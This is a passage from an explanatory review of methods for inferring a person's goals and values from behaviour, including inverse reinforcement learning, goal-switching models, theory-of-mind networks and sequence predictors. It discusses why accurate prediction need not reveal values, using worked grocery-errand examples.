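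The more kinds of mistake a model allows for, the more goals are compatible with any given action. If the woman might have forgotten the opening hours, misremembered what her neighbour eats and taken a wrong turn, almost anything she does could be an attempt to help. Designers therefore need independent evidence of how often people make each kind of mistake, but they seldom have it for everyday errands.

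### Goals that change

The grocery case assumed that the woman picks a new goal each day, so after five walks on five days, the probability that caring is her leading value would be 0.96. If she had instead chosen one goal for the whole week, we would be almost certain after five walks that the goal was to help, but the probability that caring is her leading value would not rise above 0.78. How much a long record can reveal about values therefore depends on how often goals change. An observer who mistakes one long-running goal for many separate choices will be overconfident about the person's values.

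Most research on changing goals has been on animals. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that an animal switches between a small number of reward functions. They call these "intentions", but "goals" is the better word here because they don't include plans. The switching follows a Markov chain, so the next goal depends only on the current one.

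The method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, starts with a guess at the rewards. It estimates the probability that each goal was active at each moment, then re-estimates each goal's rewards from the moments when that goal was probably active. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Researchers don't have to label the goals in advance, but they do have to decide how many there are.

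Zhu and colleagues applied the method to thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 positions and a water spout. When the model used two goals, one set of rewards led to the spout and the other back to the entrance. The researchers named these goals "thirsty" and "tired". The mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the other way round, as one would expect after a drink. The names are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretation of two maps of where mice like to go.

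A Markov chain has no memory, so a mouse that has drunk its fill is no more likely to leave than one that has just arrived. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the chain with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what the animal has done so far. They first tried it on a simulated traveller who becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier: by 15 percentage points per barrier, up to 90%. The inferred probability that the traveller had given up followed the hidden count of barriers. On the mouse data, the model achieved a log-likelihood of −0.65 on paths it had not seen, against −0.73 for a rival that remembers a fixed stretch of history. (Higher is better.)

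Goals might also strengthen and weaken over time. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models an animal's reward at any moment as a weighted mixture of a few maps. The weights drift slowly because thirst and tiredness build up gradually. In the same labyrinth, the water map dominated at first, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds.

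Zhu and colleagues predicted the mice's behaviour better than this method did, and they suggest that animals' goals change in steps. But in their simulation, their method did better even when both methods had only one goal, so part of its lead may come from how it solves for the rewards rather than from switching between goals.

It is also unclear how many goals the mice had. Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues settled on two for the thirsty mice, while Sheng and colleagues report three, the third being exploration. They chose that number partly to compare their results with earlier work. All three groups tested their models on unseen paths rather than unseen animals, so their scores don't show how well a model would do with a new mouse.

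Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Zhu's method on people. They collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in public goods games, where players decide in each round how much of their money to put into a common pot. Each contribution benefits the group, but the contributor gets back less than she put in. Earlier classifications had put 18.5% to 32% of players in categories such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues grouped players whose contributions rose and fell in similar ways, even if at different times, then fitted a model with two goals, cooperating and defecting. They identified 21.4% of the players as "Switchers", who often switch between the two goals.

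This description is more informative than "confused", and it implies that other players may do well to wait out a brief defection. But people can switch goals without switching values. Someone who cares about fairness throughout might contribute when others do and hold back when they don't. To tell whether someone's values changed, we would need a level above the goals that explains why people switch, and these models have none.

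Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long Short-Term Intention within Human Daily Behaviors*, propose a model for household robots with one layer for actions, one for short-term intentions and one for long-term intentions, which are meant to reflect a person's values. The robot offers a reminder when the two kinds of intention conflict, as when someone is absorbed in cooking and forgets to meet a friend. However, keeping an appointment is a goal rather than a value. The layers are also small transformers trained on labelled examples, so the model is hierarchical but doesn't infer values by inverting a model of how people plan.

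With all of these methods, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when rewards stay fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can change, this ambiguity can arise again at every time step. It therefore looks for the explanation with the fewest changes. That seems a sensible default, though it will miss people who often change their minds.

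### Goals as programs

So far the observer has chosen from a short list of goals. Real goals are far more varied, and many concern how things happen as well as how they end up. The woman may want her neighbour to have milk before breakfast, or to get the ice cream there before it melts.

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) represents a goal as a small computer program that scores a record of behaviour by how well it met the goal. A program for the grocery errand might check that the bag contained milk and that it later reached the neighbour's kitchen before eight o'clock, and give a point for each item delivered. Because the programs are built from reusable parts, a small set of these parts can express an unlimited number of goals.

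To see what goals people come up with, researchers put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player. They then translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. The five most common structures, such as holding an object or having it land somewhere, made up almost half of all occurrences, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also showed common sense about physical objects; nobody proposed stacking balls.

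An observer could use regularities like these to decide which goals to consider first. Davidson and colleagues suggest using goal programs as the prior in Bayesian goal inference, instead of the handful of predefined goals used in earlier models. So far this is only a proposal. They trained a scoring function to distinguish human games from scrambled versions, but it does not yet give a probability for each goal, and their participants were inventing games rather than going about their day.

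They also mention a difficulty that matters more for values. It isn't obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well at school, because no single test of behaviour would settle whether someone had achieved it. Caring for others is more abstract still. Programs therefore seem suited to the middle of the hierarchy, and values could be represented by how probable they make each program. Davidson and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to represent an abstract goal as a distribution over many programs.

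*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) writes the whole hierarchy as a program that makes random choices. A designer could have the program pick an errand, then a shop, then a route, and use existing route-planning software without rewriting it.

### The cost of computing it

With a short list of goals, the calculation is easy. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) keeps a probability for each goal, multiplies it by the probability of each new action under that goal, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Planning takes most of the computation, because the planner has to run for every goal on the list. Adding values takes little extra computation, because the plan for a given goal doesn't depend on the value behind it. A model with nineteen values therefore needs no more planning than a model with two.

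When goals have parts, the number of possible goals grows quickly. In Nakahashi's warehouse, a worker could take at most one of three items from each of three rows, which allows 63 different lists. Ten rows would allow over a million. Routines cause a similar problem. Cundy and Filan calculate that if a person can reach each of $m$ landmarks by a routine from $n$ other places, there can be $n^m$ sequences of options to add up. Ten landmarks and five places give almost ten million. Memory also adds to the computation if the model treats each possible history as a separate position. Sheng and colleagues note that remembering two positions in the mouse labyrinth turns 127 positions into 16,129.

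Researchers have several ways of reducing the computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* follows a sample of possible goals and plans, and extends each plan only when a new action arrives. This works because the simulated person doesn't plan far ahead either. Researchers can also discard explanations that look improbable early on, but Cundy and Filan warn that this requires great confidence in the model of human behaviour, since a wrong model will discard the true explanation. Sheng and colleagues use the network to summarise histories instead of storing them, and their model trains in minutes on a laptop. Ashwood and colleagues needed 20 minutes for about 4,000 decisions. Both figures are for small, fully mapped environments, much smaller than the one a person lives in during an ordinary week.

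*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) saves effort by leaving out the planner altogether. A language model writes short programs that describe how someone might behave, and Bayes' rule weights each program by how well it fits what the person has done:

$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{program}) \prod_t P(a_t \mid \text{situation}_t, \text{program})$$

Running such a program takes much less computation than planning for every goal, and it probably describes much of daily life fairly well, since people often follow scripts rather than weigh alternatives. But a program that has the woman walk next door with groceries every Thursday doesn't include her reason for going. When she gets a car, the program will still predict that she walks, unless it has a rule for cars.

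## How does an end-to-end predictor learn about a person?

An end-to-end predictor learns only to predict what comes next, without a planner or a list of goals. Its defenders think this can be enough to learn about a person, because a network that predicts people well may have to learn something about what they are trying to do.

### Turning behaviour into tokens

A sequence model reads a list of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, so engineers first have to decide how to turn a day into tokens. *SAGA* (2026), a model of how people use an online service, uses seven tokens for each action, six for its attributes and one as a separator. An earlier model, PinFM, used one token per action. With separate tokens, a network can predict an action one attribute at a time. For the grocery errand, it might predict the time, then the place given the time, then what the woman does there.

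Tokens can also be ordinary words. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used 1.9 million screenshots taken over four weeks from the phones of 20 people. A vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) converted them into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. The descriptions are imperfect and already contain some interpretation. If the vision-language model writes "arranged a visit to a neighbour" rather than "sent a message", it has inferred part of the person's goal before the predictor starts to learn.

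### The training objective

At each position in the sequence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts its weights, written $w$ here, to reduce the average loss over the $T$ tokens in the record:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the woman has just left the supermarket. The network assigns a probability of 0.5 to going home, 0.3 to the neighbour's house and 0.2 to the gym. She goes to the neighbour's, so the loss for this token is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. The network computes these probabilities from a raw score for each option. The training step raises the neighbour's score in proportion to 0.7, which is 1 minus its predicted probability, and lowers the scores for home and the gym in proportion to 0.5 and 0.2. If the scores changed by exactly those amounts, the probability of the neighbour's house would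 rise to 0.56 and the loss would fall to 0.57. Real steps are much smaller, because the same weights are also used for every other prediction.

Over many such evenings, the network minimises its average loss by matching the true frequencies. If she goes to the neighbour's 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.93 for an overconfident 0.95. The loss formula doesn't include her reasons for going.

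Some models use variations on this objective. The life2vec model, in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), fills in hidden events in a person's life and also learns about the order of events. Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, computes the loss only on the tokens that record people's choices. Shaikh and colleagues' model, LongNAP, reads 16 recent actions and writes out a prediction of the next eight. A separate language model rates how closely the prediction matches what the person then did. Training rewards highly rated predictions, which can include ones that get the activity right but the details wrong.

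### An embedding, a history or personal weights

So far, the only information specific to the woman in the network is her recent actions. An embedding can add more. It is a list of numbers that a network computes from her past behaviour and then uses in its predictions. Embeddings take up little storage. *TokenMinds* (2026) describes a video recommendation system that needs 4,608 bytes per user for an embedding. If the system summarises the user as a short series of tokens instead, it needs 1,280 bytes, about as much as 200 words of plain text. But anything the summary leaves out is unavailable later, and the network has to select what to keep before anyone knows which questions will come up.

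The other common method is to put the person's history into the model's input, or context. The model can then use a new fact without further training, such as a two o'clock meeting the person has just seen on her calendar. A full history is too long for the context, so LongNAP searches it for relevant parts. When someone receives reviews of a research paper, for example, the model first writes a guess about what might happen next. It uses the guess to search its earlier notes on this person, and might find that she delegates work and prefers a particular messaging app. It then revises the guess and predicts that she will message her coauthors to divide up the revisions.

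Engineers can also train separate weights for each person. Shaikh and colleagues did this with two weeks of data per person and tested the models on the fourth week. For five of the participants, these personal models had an average similarity score of 0.38 out of 1. A single model trained on ten other people and given only these five people's histories scored about 0.26. The best model without such training, Google's Gemini given examples from each person's past, scored about 0.23. The test periods may not match exactly, but the gap suggests that much of what makes a person predictable did not carry over from other people. Without the search through past notes, the personal models' average fell to 0.32, so the history helped even a model with personal weights.

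An embedding can also set the predictor's weights. Higashi's *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* compresses a person's choices in one task into an embedding of a few numbers, which sets the weights of a network that predicts her choices in another task.

### Machine Theory of Mind

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, gave an early demonstration that a network can learn to summarise individuals. Their system, ToMnet, has three parts that train together. A character network $f$ turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers, and ToMnet adds up the lists:

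$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\text{episode}_j)$$

A second network summarises what the agent has done in the current episode. The third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the places it will pass through. Because the character summary is a sum, it doesn't depend on the order of past episodes, so it suits stable traits better than changing ones.

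The agents were computer programs moving around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. In the first experiment, each agent chose at random among five actions, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents had one action that they almost always took. Seeing an agent from this population move left once should raise the probability that it will do so again from 20% to 96%. In a population of more erratic agents, the same observation should raise it only to 25%. This is the same kind of calculation as the earlier estimate of how often the woman helps. ToMnet's predictions came close to the correct Bayesian answers without being given the formula, but they were worse for agents from a population on which it had not trained. So the weights encoded a prior for the population, and the embedding held what was particular to the agent.

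The next agents each preferred one of four objects. Rabinowitz and colleagues never gave ToMnet these preferences, but when its embedding had only two numbers, agents that preferred the same object ended up close together. In another test, a fifth of the agents faced a heavy penalty for moving, so they usually took the nearest object. If ToMnet had observed an agent going a long way for an object, it predicted that the agent would seek that object again from any starting point. Its predictions were less certain when the agent had taken the nearest object. Nakahashi's warehouse model makes a similar inference from detours, but only because its designers gave it a planner.

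The embeddings became harder to interpret when the agents were neural networks themselves. Two numbers were too few for good predictions. With eight, the researchers could find little structure, so they added a penalty for storing information:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prediction}} + \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far an agent's embedding departs from a default shared by all agents, and $\beta$, which earlier stood for the consistency of a person's choices, is now the strength of the penalty. The embedding then keeps information only if it improves prediction by more than it increases the penalty. With the penalty added, two of the embedding's numbers encoded the kind of agent, two encoded its favourite object and four went unused. From the embeddings, the researchers also discovered that one kind of agent came in two types, one circling the walls clockwise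 and the other anticlockwise.

Some of the agents were blind, so they couldn't act on their preference for an object. For these agents, the part of the embedding that encoded the favourite object stayed at the default. Similarly, if a person never had a chance to act on a value, a predictor would leave the part of the embedding for that value at the default.

Later systems store what they learn about an individual differently. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes Trait-ToM, which replaces the summary with "fast weights" that the network sets anew for each agent. Researchers now often start from a pretrained language or vision-language model, as Shaikh and colleagues did. The model already has general knowledge about people from its training text, so it mainly has to learn about the individual from the behavioural records.

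### Habits in first-person video

A camera on the woman's glasses would record much more of the errand than her phone does, including what she buys and what she says at the door. According to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), the Ego4D collection contains 3,670 hours of such video from 931 people. A model can learn from the whole collection how people cook, but about four hours per person is too little for it to learn any one person's weekly routine.

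*EgoSelf* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset with far fewer people and much more video of each. Its six participants wore cameras for seven days while preparing a party. The system turns 30-second clips into events, each with a description, a place, a time, the objects involved and anything said. It links related events in a graph and summarises the person's frequent behaviours in a written profile. The model learns habits by using the events up to some point to predict a summary of what the person did next.

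The researchers then asked the system questions about one of the participants. It answered 40.6% correctly on average, compared with 36.0% for EgoGPT, an earlier model for the same kind of video. On questions about habits, the system scored 44.3% and EgoGPT scored 31.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to habit learning, but they did not test the system without it, so the graph or the profile might account for the whole improvement.

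Habits are also very different from values. The profile keeps behaviours that recur often and discards the rest as noise, which is sensible for predicting what the woman will eat for breakfast. But the one afternoon she spends at the hospital with her neighbour may reveal more about what she values than a month of breakfasts.

### Getting values out

The most direct way to infer a person's values with such a network is to add a small output layer, called a head, and train it to predict her score on a values questionnaire from her embedding. This training requires people who have supplied both questionnaire answers and behavioural records.

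Life2vec comes close to this method, but it predicts personality rather than values. Its summary of a person depends on the prediction task, so training it to predict personality arranges the summaries around whatever helps with that. A head trained to predict values would likewise depend on the questionnaire and the population that answered it.

A head also understates how far unusual people are from average. If it minimises squared error and its predictions correlate 0.4 with the true scores, someone whose regard for tradition is two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, get a prediction only 0.32 standard deviations above it ($0.4^2 \times 2$). The predictions would look reasonable across the population but make most people seem to have ordinary values.

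A second method is to ask a language model to name the person's values from her record. This needs no questionnaire scores and can name values that no questionnaire includes. LongNAP already produces notes of this kind, such as that a user procrastinates heavily on writing papers. Removing the written reasoning lowered the average score of the personal models from 0.38 to 0.30. But Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is accurate and whether it reflects how the model reaches its prediction. They also point out that a procrastinator, like the smoker who wishes to quit, may not want help continuing the habit.

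Some evidence suggests that such explanations depend on the behaviour in the data. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a language model to reason in words before predicting what share of people would choose each of two gambles. When they replaced the human choices with those of a simulated chooser that always maximised expected winnings, the model's explanations changed to match. This makes it less likely that the model was repeating standard psychological explanations regardless of the data. However, the model was explaining the choices of a group, and a plausible explanation of a group's choices can be wrong about any individual in it.

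Language models can also express appropriate uncertainty about goals. In examples from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was given one move in a block-stacking puzzle and had to choose among listed goals. When the move fitted several goals, the model sometimes gave them equal probability. But there is usually no such list for a person's values, and a model can produce a plausible motive for almost any errand.

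In the third method, called probing, researchers look for values inside the trained network. They freeze the network and train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property of the person from the network's internal activations. They still need labels for some people, but often fewer than training a whole network would require. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may not use it. A probe can also miss information that is present in a form a linear classifier can't read.

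### The case for leaving out the mental steps

The main argument for end-to-end prediction is that nobody has to write down what people might want. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, argue that experts find behaviour hard to express in a model, and that hand-written models are often biased or wrong. A network can also learn from every recorded action, including the many that fit no goal on a designer's list. Once trained, it predicts quickly, because the heavy computation happens during training.

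Researchers who want to know the goal may still need a list of possible goals, however. Most of the networks that Maynard and colleagues trained needed examples labelled with the true goal and could only choose from a fixed set of goals. One network for predicting destinations avoided the fixed set by giving a probability to every square on the map, but there is no obvious equivalent of that map for values.

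Defenders can reply that a network may learn to represent goals without labels, because doing so improves its predictions. Someone visiting a neighbour will turn left, ring a bell and wait, and a network that represents the destination can predict all three actions. ToMnet's embeddings support this argument, as does *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), which trained a six-layer transformer on agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid. The data contained no subgoal labels, but probes could partly recover the subgoals from the network's internal states, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers.

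That is a real effect, though a probe that is right half the time would be a poor guide to what an agent wants. After long training, accuracy also fell again near the output, possibly because the last layers only need to represent the next action. If so, a researcher who probed only those layers would underestimate what the network had learned.

An experiment with simulated pedestrians provides some evidence against relying on emergent goals. Doering and colleagues compared a model that has separate parts for beliefs, desires and intentions to one that uses context without this structure. Halfway through a new pedestrian's walk, the structured model picked the right destination 36.1% of the time and the context model 28.8%. By the end of the walk, the figures were 56.9% and 43.3%. Extra supervision did not help the context model (42.8%). But the simulator itself gave the pedestrians beliefs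 and preferences, so the structured model had an advantage that it might not have with real people.

Training a network to predict a person's actions is more likely to make it represent a goal if the goal affects many of those actions. In Shaikh and colleagues' data, each person has about 18,000 actions in four weeks. Suppose that four of the woman's are deliveries to her neighbour, and that representing her concern for him would raise the predicted probability of each from 0.05 to 0.5. That would reduce the loss by 2.3 for each delivery, but by only 0.0005 per action when averaged over the four weeks. A slightly better forecast of how she scrolls through her messages would reduce the average loss by as much. The reduction would be larger if the same concern also helped to predict her calls, purchases and the evenings she keeps free. Values are supposed to affect many kinds of action in this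 way, but the questionnaire studies suggest that their effect on any one act is small.

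## Why can a model predict behaviour well and still get values wrong?

The main argument for modelling goals, beliefs and plans is that even a perfect forecast of someone's behaviour would not determine what they value. People with very different values can act identically if they also differ in what they believe or how well they plan. To tell them apart, an observer has to assume something about how values lead to actions. Hierarchical cognitive models include such an assumption, unlike end-to-end predictors. This is an advantage only if the assumption is roughly right, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than having none.

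### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the person always acts optimally. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every behaviour optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of the options unchanged. The ambiguity matters when it leaves the ranking itself unclear. If the woman takes groceries to her neighbour every free evening, her record doesn't show whether she would rather go to the gym or watch television when the neighbour is away. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

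People's values are easier to infer when they choose imperfectly. Under noisy rationality, someone who cooks on 70% of evenings, orders a takeaway on 20% and eats toast on 10% reveals how she ranks all three. If she always cooked, we would learn only that cooking is her favourite. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing that observing people in several environments narrows the possible rewards further.

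Ng and Russell's own remedy was a rule for choosing one reward function from the set. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the rule as requiring the observed behaviour to earn more reward than every alternative by a margin. The rule selects a single reward function, but we have no reason to expect it to be the right one. Someone who only slightly prefers helping her neighbour to going to the gym would appear to have a strong preference.

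### An optimiser and an anti-optimiser

So far the observer has known how the person plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who must infer both the person's planning and their values from the same behaviour. They define a planner, $p$, as whatever turns a reward function, $R$, into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour, $\pi$, in every situation. She must find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

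Far too many pairs qualify. Suppose that the woman has three options this evening, with these made-up values:

| Option | Worth to an optimiser who cares about her neighbour | Worth to an anti-optimiser who hates him |
|---|---|---|
| Take him groceries | 2 | −2 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Play loud music against his wall | −2 | 2 |

The optimiser picks the option that is worth most to her, and the anti-optimiser picks the one that is worth least to her. Both take him groceries. If the shop is shut, both stay at home. No other situation would separate them either, because reversing all the values and also reversing the rule for choosing always leads back to the same choice. If $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite, then

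$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Both accounts predict her perfectly, but an assistant that believed the second would buy her a louder stereo.

Choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the anti-optimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and "pick the lowest" is about as short an instruction as "pick the highest". This measure also favours some useless accounts. In one, the woman values nothing and has a fixed response to each situation. In another, she values each thing she does for its own sake at the moment she does it. A program for her behaviour needs only a few more lines to become either account.

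A sensible account probably takes a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible account would have to include such details for every bias. They conjecture that the sensible account takes a longer program, but don't prove it. The program's length also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is a single character.

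They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how rational they are, which behaviour alone cannot supply. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

The problem would hardly matter in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one. The problem does matter for values, because an assistant has to act on one account of a person's values or the other.

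Almost everyone accepts that people usually try to get what they want, so the anti-optimiser is easy to dismiss, but the same swap is much harder to dismiss for a single habit. Someone who smokes every day might enjoy smoking and plan well, or want to quit and plan badly. If we asked her which, her answer would be more behaviour to interpret, and to rely on it we would have to assume that she knows her own values and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

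### Allowing for ignorance and temptation

Evans and colleagues show how much an assumption about mistakes can matter. Their model is given the path of a fictional person looking for lunch on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is slightly nearer the start, and the other is on the short route to the café.

The model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people multiply the worth of something $d$ days away by

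$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient they are. With $k = 1$, \$110 tomorrow feels like \$55, so the person takes \$100 today instead. But \$110 in 31 days feels like \$3.44 and \$100 in 30 days like \$3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger amount. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this and a "sophisticated" one does.

Suppose someone takes the short route towards the café and ends up in the doughnut shop beside it. The shop's other branch was nearer if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and she was almost at the café if she wanted to go there. A standard model therefore has to attribute at least part of her walk to noise. The model of Evans and colleagues can instead infer that she is a naive planner who wanted to go to the café and gave in to temptation. It can also infer roughly how much she wanted to go there, which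 was enough to set off in that direction but not enough to resist the doughnuts. A sophisticated planner with similar tastes might take a longer route to avoid them.

In one example, a person has a doughnut on two occasions and goes to the café once, by the longer route. A model that doesn't account for time-inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. The full model, which does account for it, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and a higher one if its designers assume that people seldom act at random.

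Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations for the two walks after seeing earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker believed. Like the model, they favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. For instance, the walker on the longer route might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

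Fifty people also judged the example with three lunches, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. This is only weak support for the model. The stated margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split, and the usual formula for fifty people gives a margin of about 14 points. The share of judges who chose the café also doesn't measure how likely each judge thought that preference was. If every judge had thought it 59% likely, almost all of them should have chosen the café.

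People seem to make allowances for ignorance and temptation when they infer someone's preferences, and doing so can reverse the preference they infer. But the walker was fictional, so there was no true preference to compare with the model's answer. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

### When the truer account predicts worse

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a model can get a person's values wrong when it misrepresents what she can do, what she knows or what she is planning for. For instance, if someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a model that doesn't allow for forgetting might infer that she likes resetting them.

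Another simulation involves a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. A model that assumes noisy rationality predicts that someone who cared about the task would do it on the first day. After six days of waiting, the model assigns a very high probability to Alice caring less about finishing the task than about avoiding the work. When she finishes it, the model attributes all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

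Steinhardt and Evans explain why judging models by their predictions might not favour the better model of a person. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that wrongly assumes she enjoys boring work still predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

The loss used to train sequence models can be lower for that account than for a model with the right goal. If the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, its total loss is 5.6, most of it from the last day. A second model includes the goal but overestimates how many days off she takes, so it gives what she actually does a probability of only 0.94 each day. Its total loss is 6.2, so choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the one that is wrong about why she works.

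Steinhardt and Evans mention a precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory represents sentences as trees, but the most successful models at the time for predicting the next word mostly treated language as a simple sequence. The tree structure improved predictions only in uncommon cases. Understanding someone's long-term goals might likewise improve predictions of their behaviour only occasionally.

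If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the enjoyment model will wrongly predict that she carries on with the boring work, so more varied data could expose that mistake. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case in which no amount of variety would help. Bob would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to start again anyway. A model in which he values smoking predicts him correctly in every case, but Steinhardt and Evans don't think this shows that he values it. They conclude that predicting people's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. They suggest that predicting what people would choose after careful reflection might be sufficient, though nobody knows how to do that reliably.

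### A goal missing from the list

These examples favour richer models of the mind, but they also cast doubt on any model that people could write, since none will be complete. For example, in the original case of the woman with the groceries, the observer considered two goals, helping the neighbour and getting exercise. After she had walked over once and driven over once, the probability that caring was her leading value was 0.85.

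Now suppose she might also be making paid deliveries. She has this goal with probability 0.5 whichever value leads, which halves the probabilities of the other two goals. If she is being paid, she walks over with probability 0.4 when she has no car, and drives over with probability 0.8 once she has one.

| | Caring leads | Health leads |
|---|---|---|
| Her goal is to help | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Her goal is exercise | 0.15 | 0.40 |
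| Her goal is to earn the fee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She walks over, for any reason | 0.355 | 0.28 |
| She drives over, for any reason | 0.6875 | 0.50 |
| Probability after both trips | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The same two trips now raise the probability that she cares from 0.5 to only 0.64, so the model with two goals was overconfident.

More data can make this worse. Suppose health really is her leading value, she sometimes makes paid deliveries, and the observer starts again from 0.5 after she buys the car. Over the next thirty days she drives over on fifteen of them, exactly as the three-goal model predicts for someone like her.

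| | Model with two goals | Model that includes paid delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that caring leads, after thirty days | 0.998 | 0.09 |
| Forecast that she drives over the next day | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The model with two goals now assigns nearly all its probability to the wrong value. It predicts that someone who puts health first would drive over on 20% of days and someone who puts caring first would do so on 57.5%, and the actual rate of 50% is much closer to the second figure. Yet its forecast is only about seven percentage points too high, and it would take about 170 days of records to distinguish a gap of that size clearly from chance.

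A simple predictor that counted her trips would forecast 0.5 and would not estimate her values. Here it would be more accurate and less misleading than the cognitive model. It would lose that advantage if someone trained it to produce value scores. If most deliveries in the training data were favours, it too would give her a high score for caring.

Designers can add a catch-all goal, such as "something else", under which many actions are fairly likely. This should make the model less confident. But the designers would have to guess how often people pursue this goal, and whether people with some values pursue it more often than others.

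### How small an error is enough

A model that omits paid deliveries misses half of what the woman does, so perhaps we should expect it to fail. Skalse and Abate (2024) examine much smaller errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and uses a standard model in which people act optimally or nearly so. They measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale from 0, where both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where the rankings are opposite.

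Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that with noisy rationality, a wrong value of $\beta$ (how consistently people choose what they value more) does not change the inferred ranking. It only scales all the rewards by the same factor. The finding that setting $\beta$ too high does particular harm is compatible with this result because it concerns what an observer concludes from limited data. An observer who sets $\beta$ too high can easily read too much into a single takeaway, but would still get the order right if they knew exactly how often the person cooks.

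Errors in other parameters can do much more harm. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

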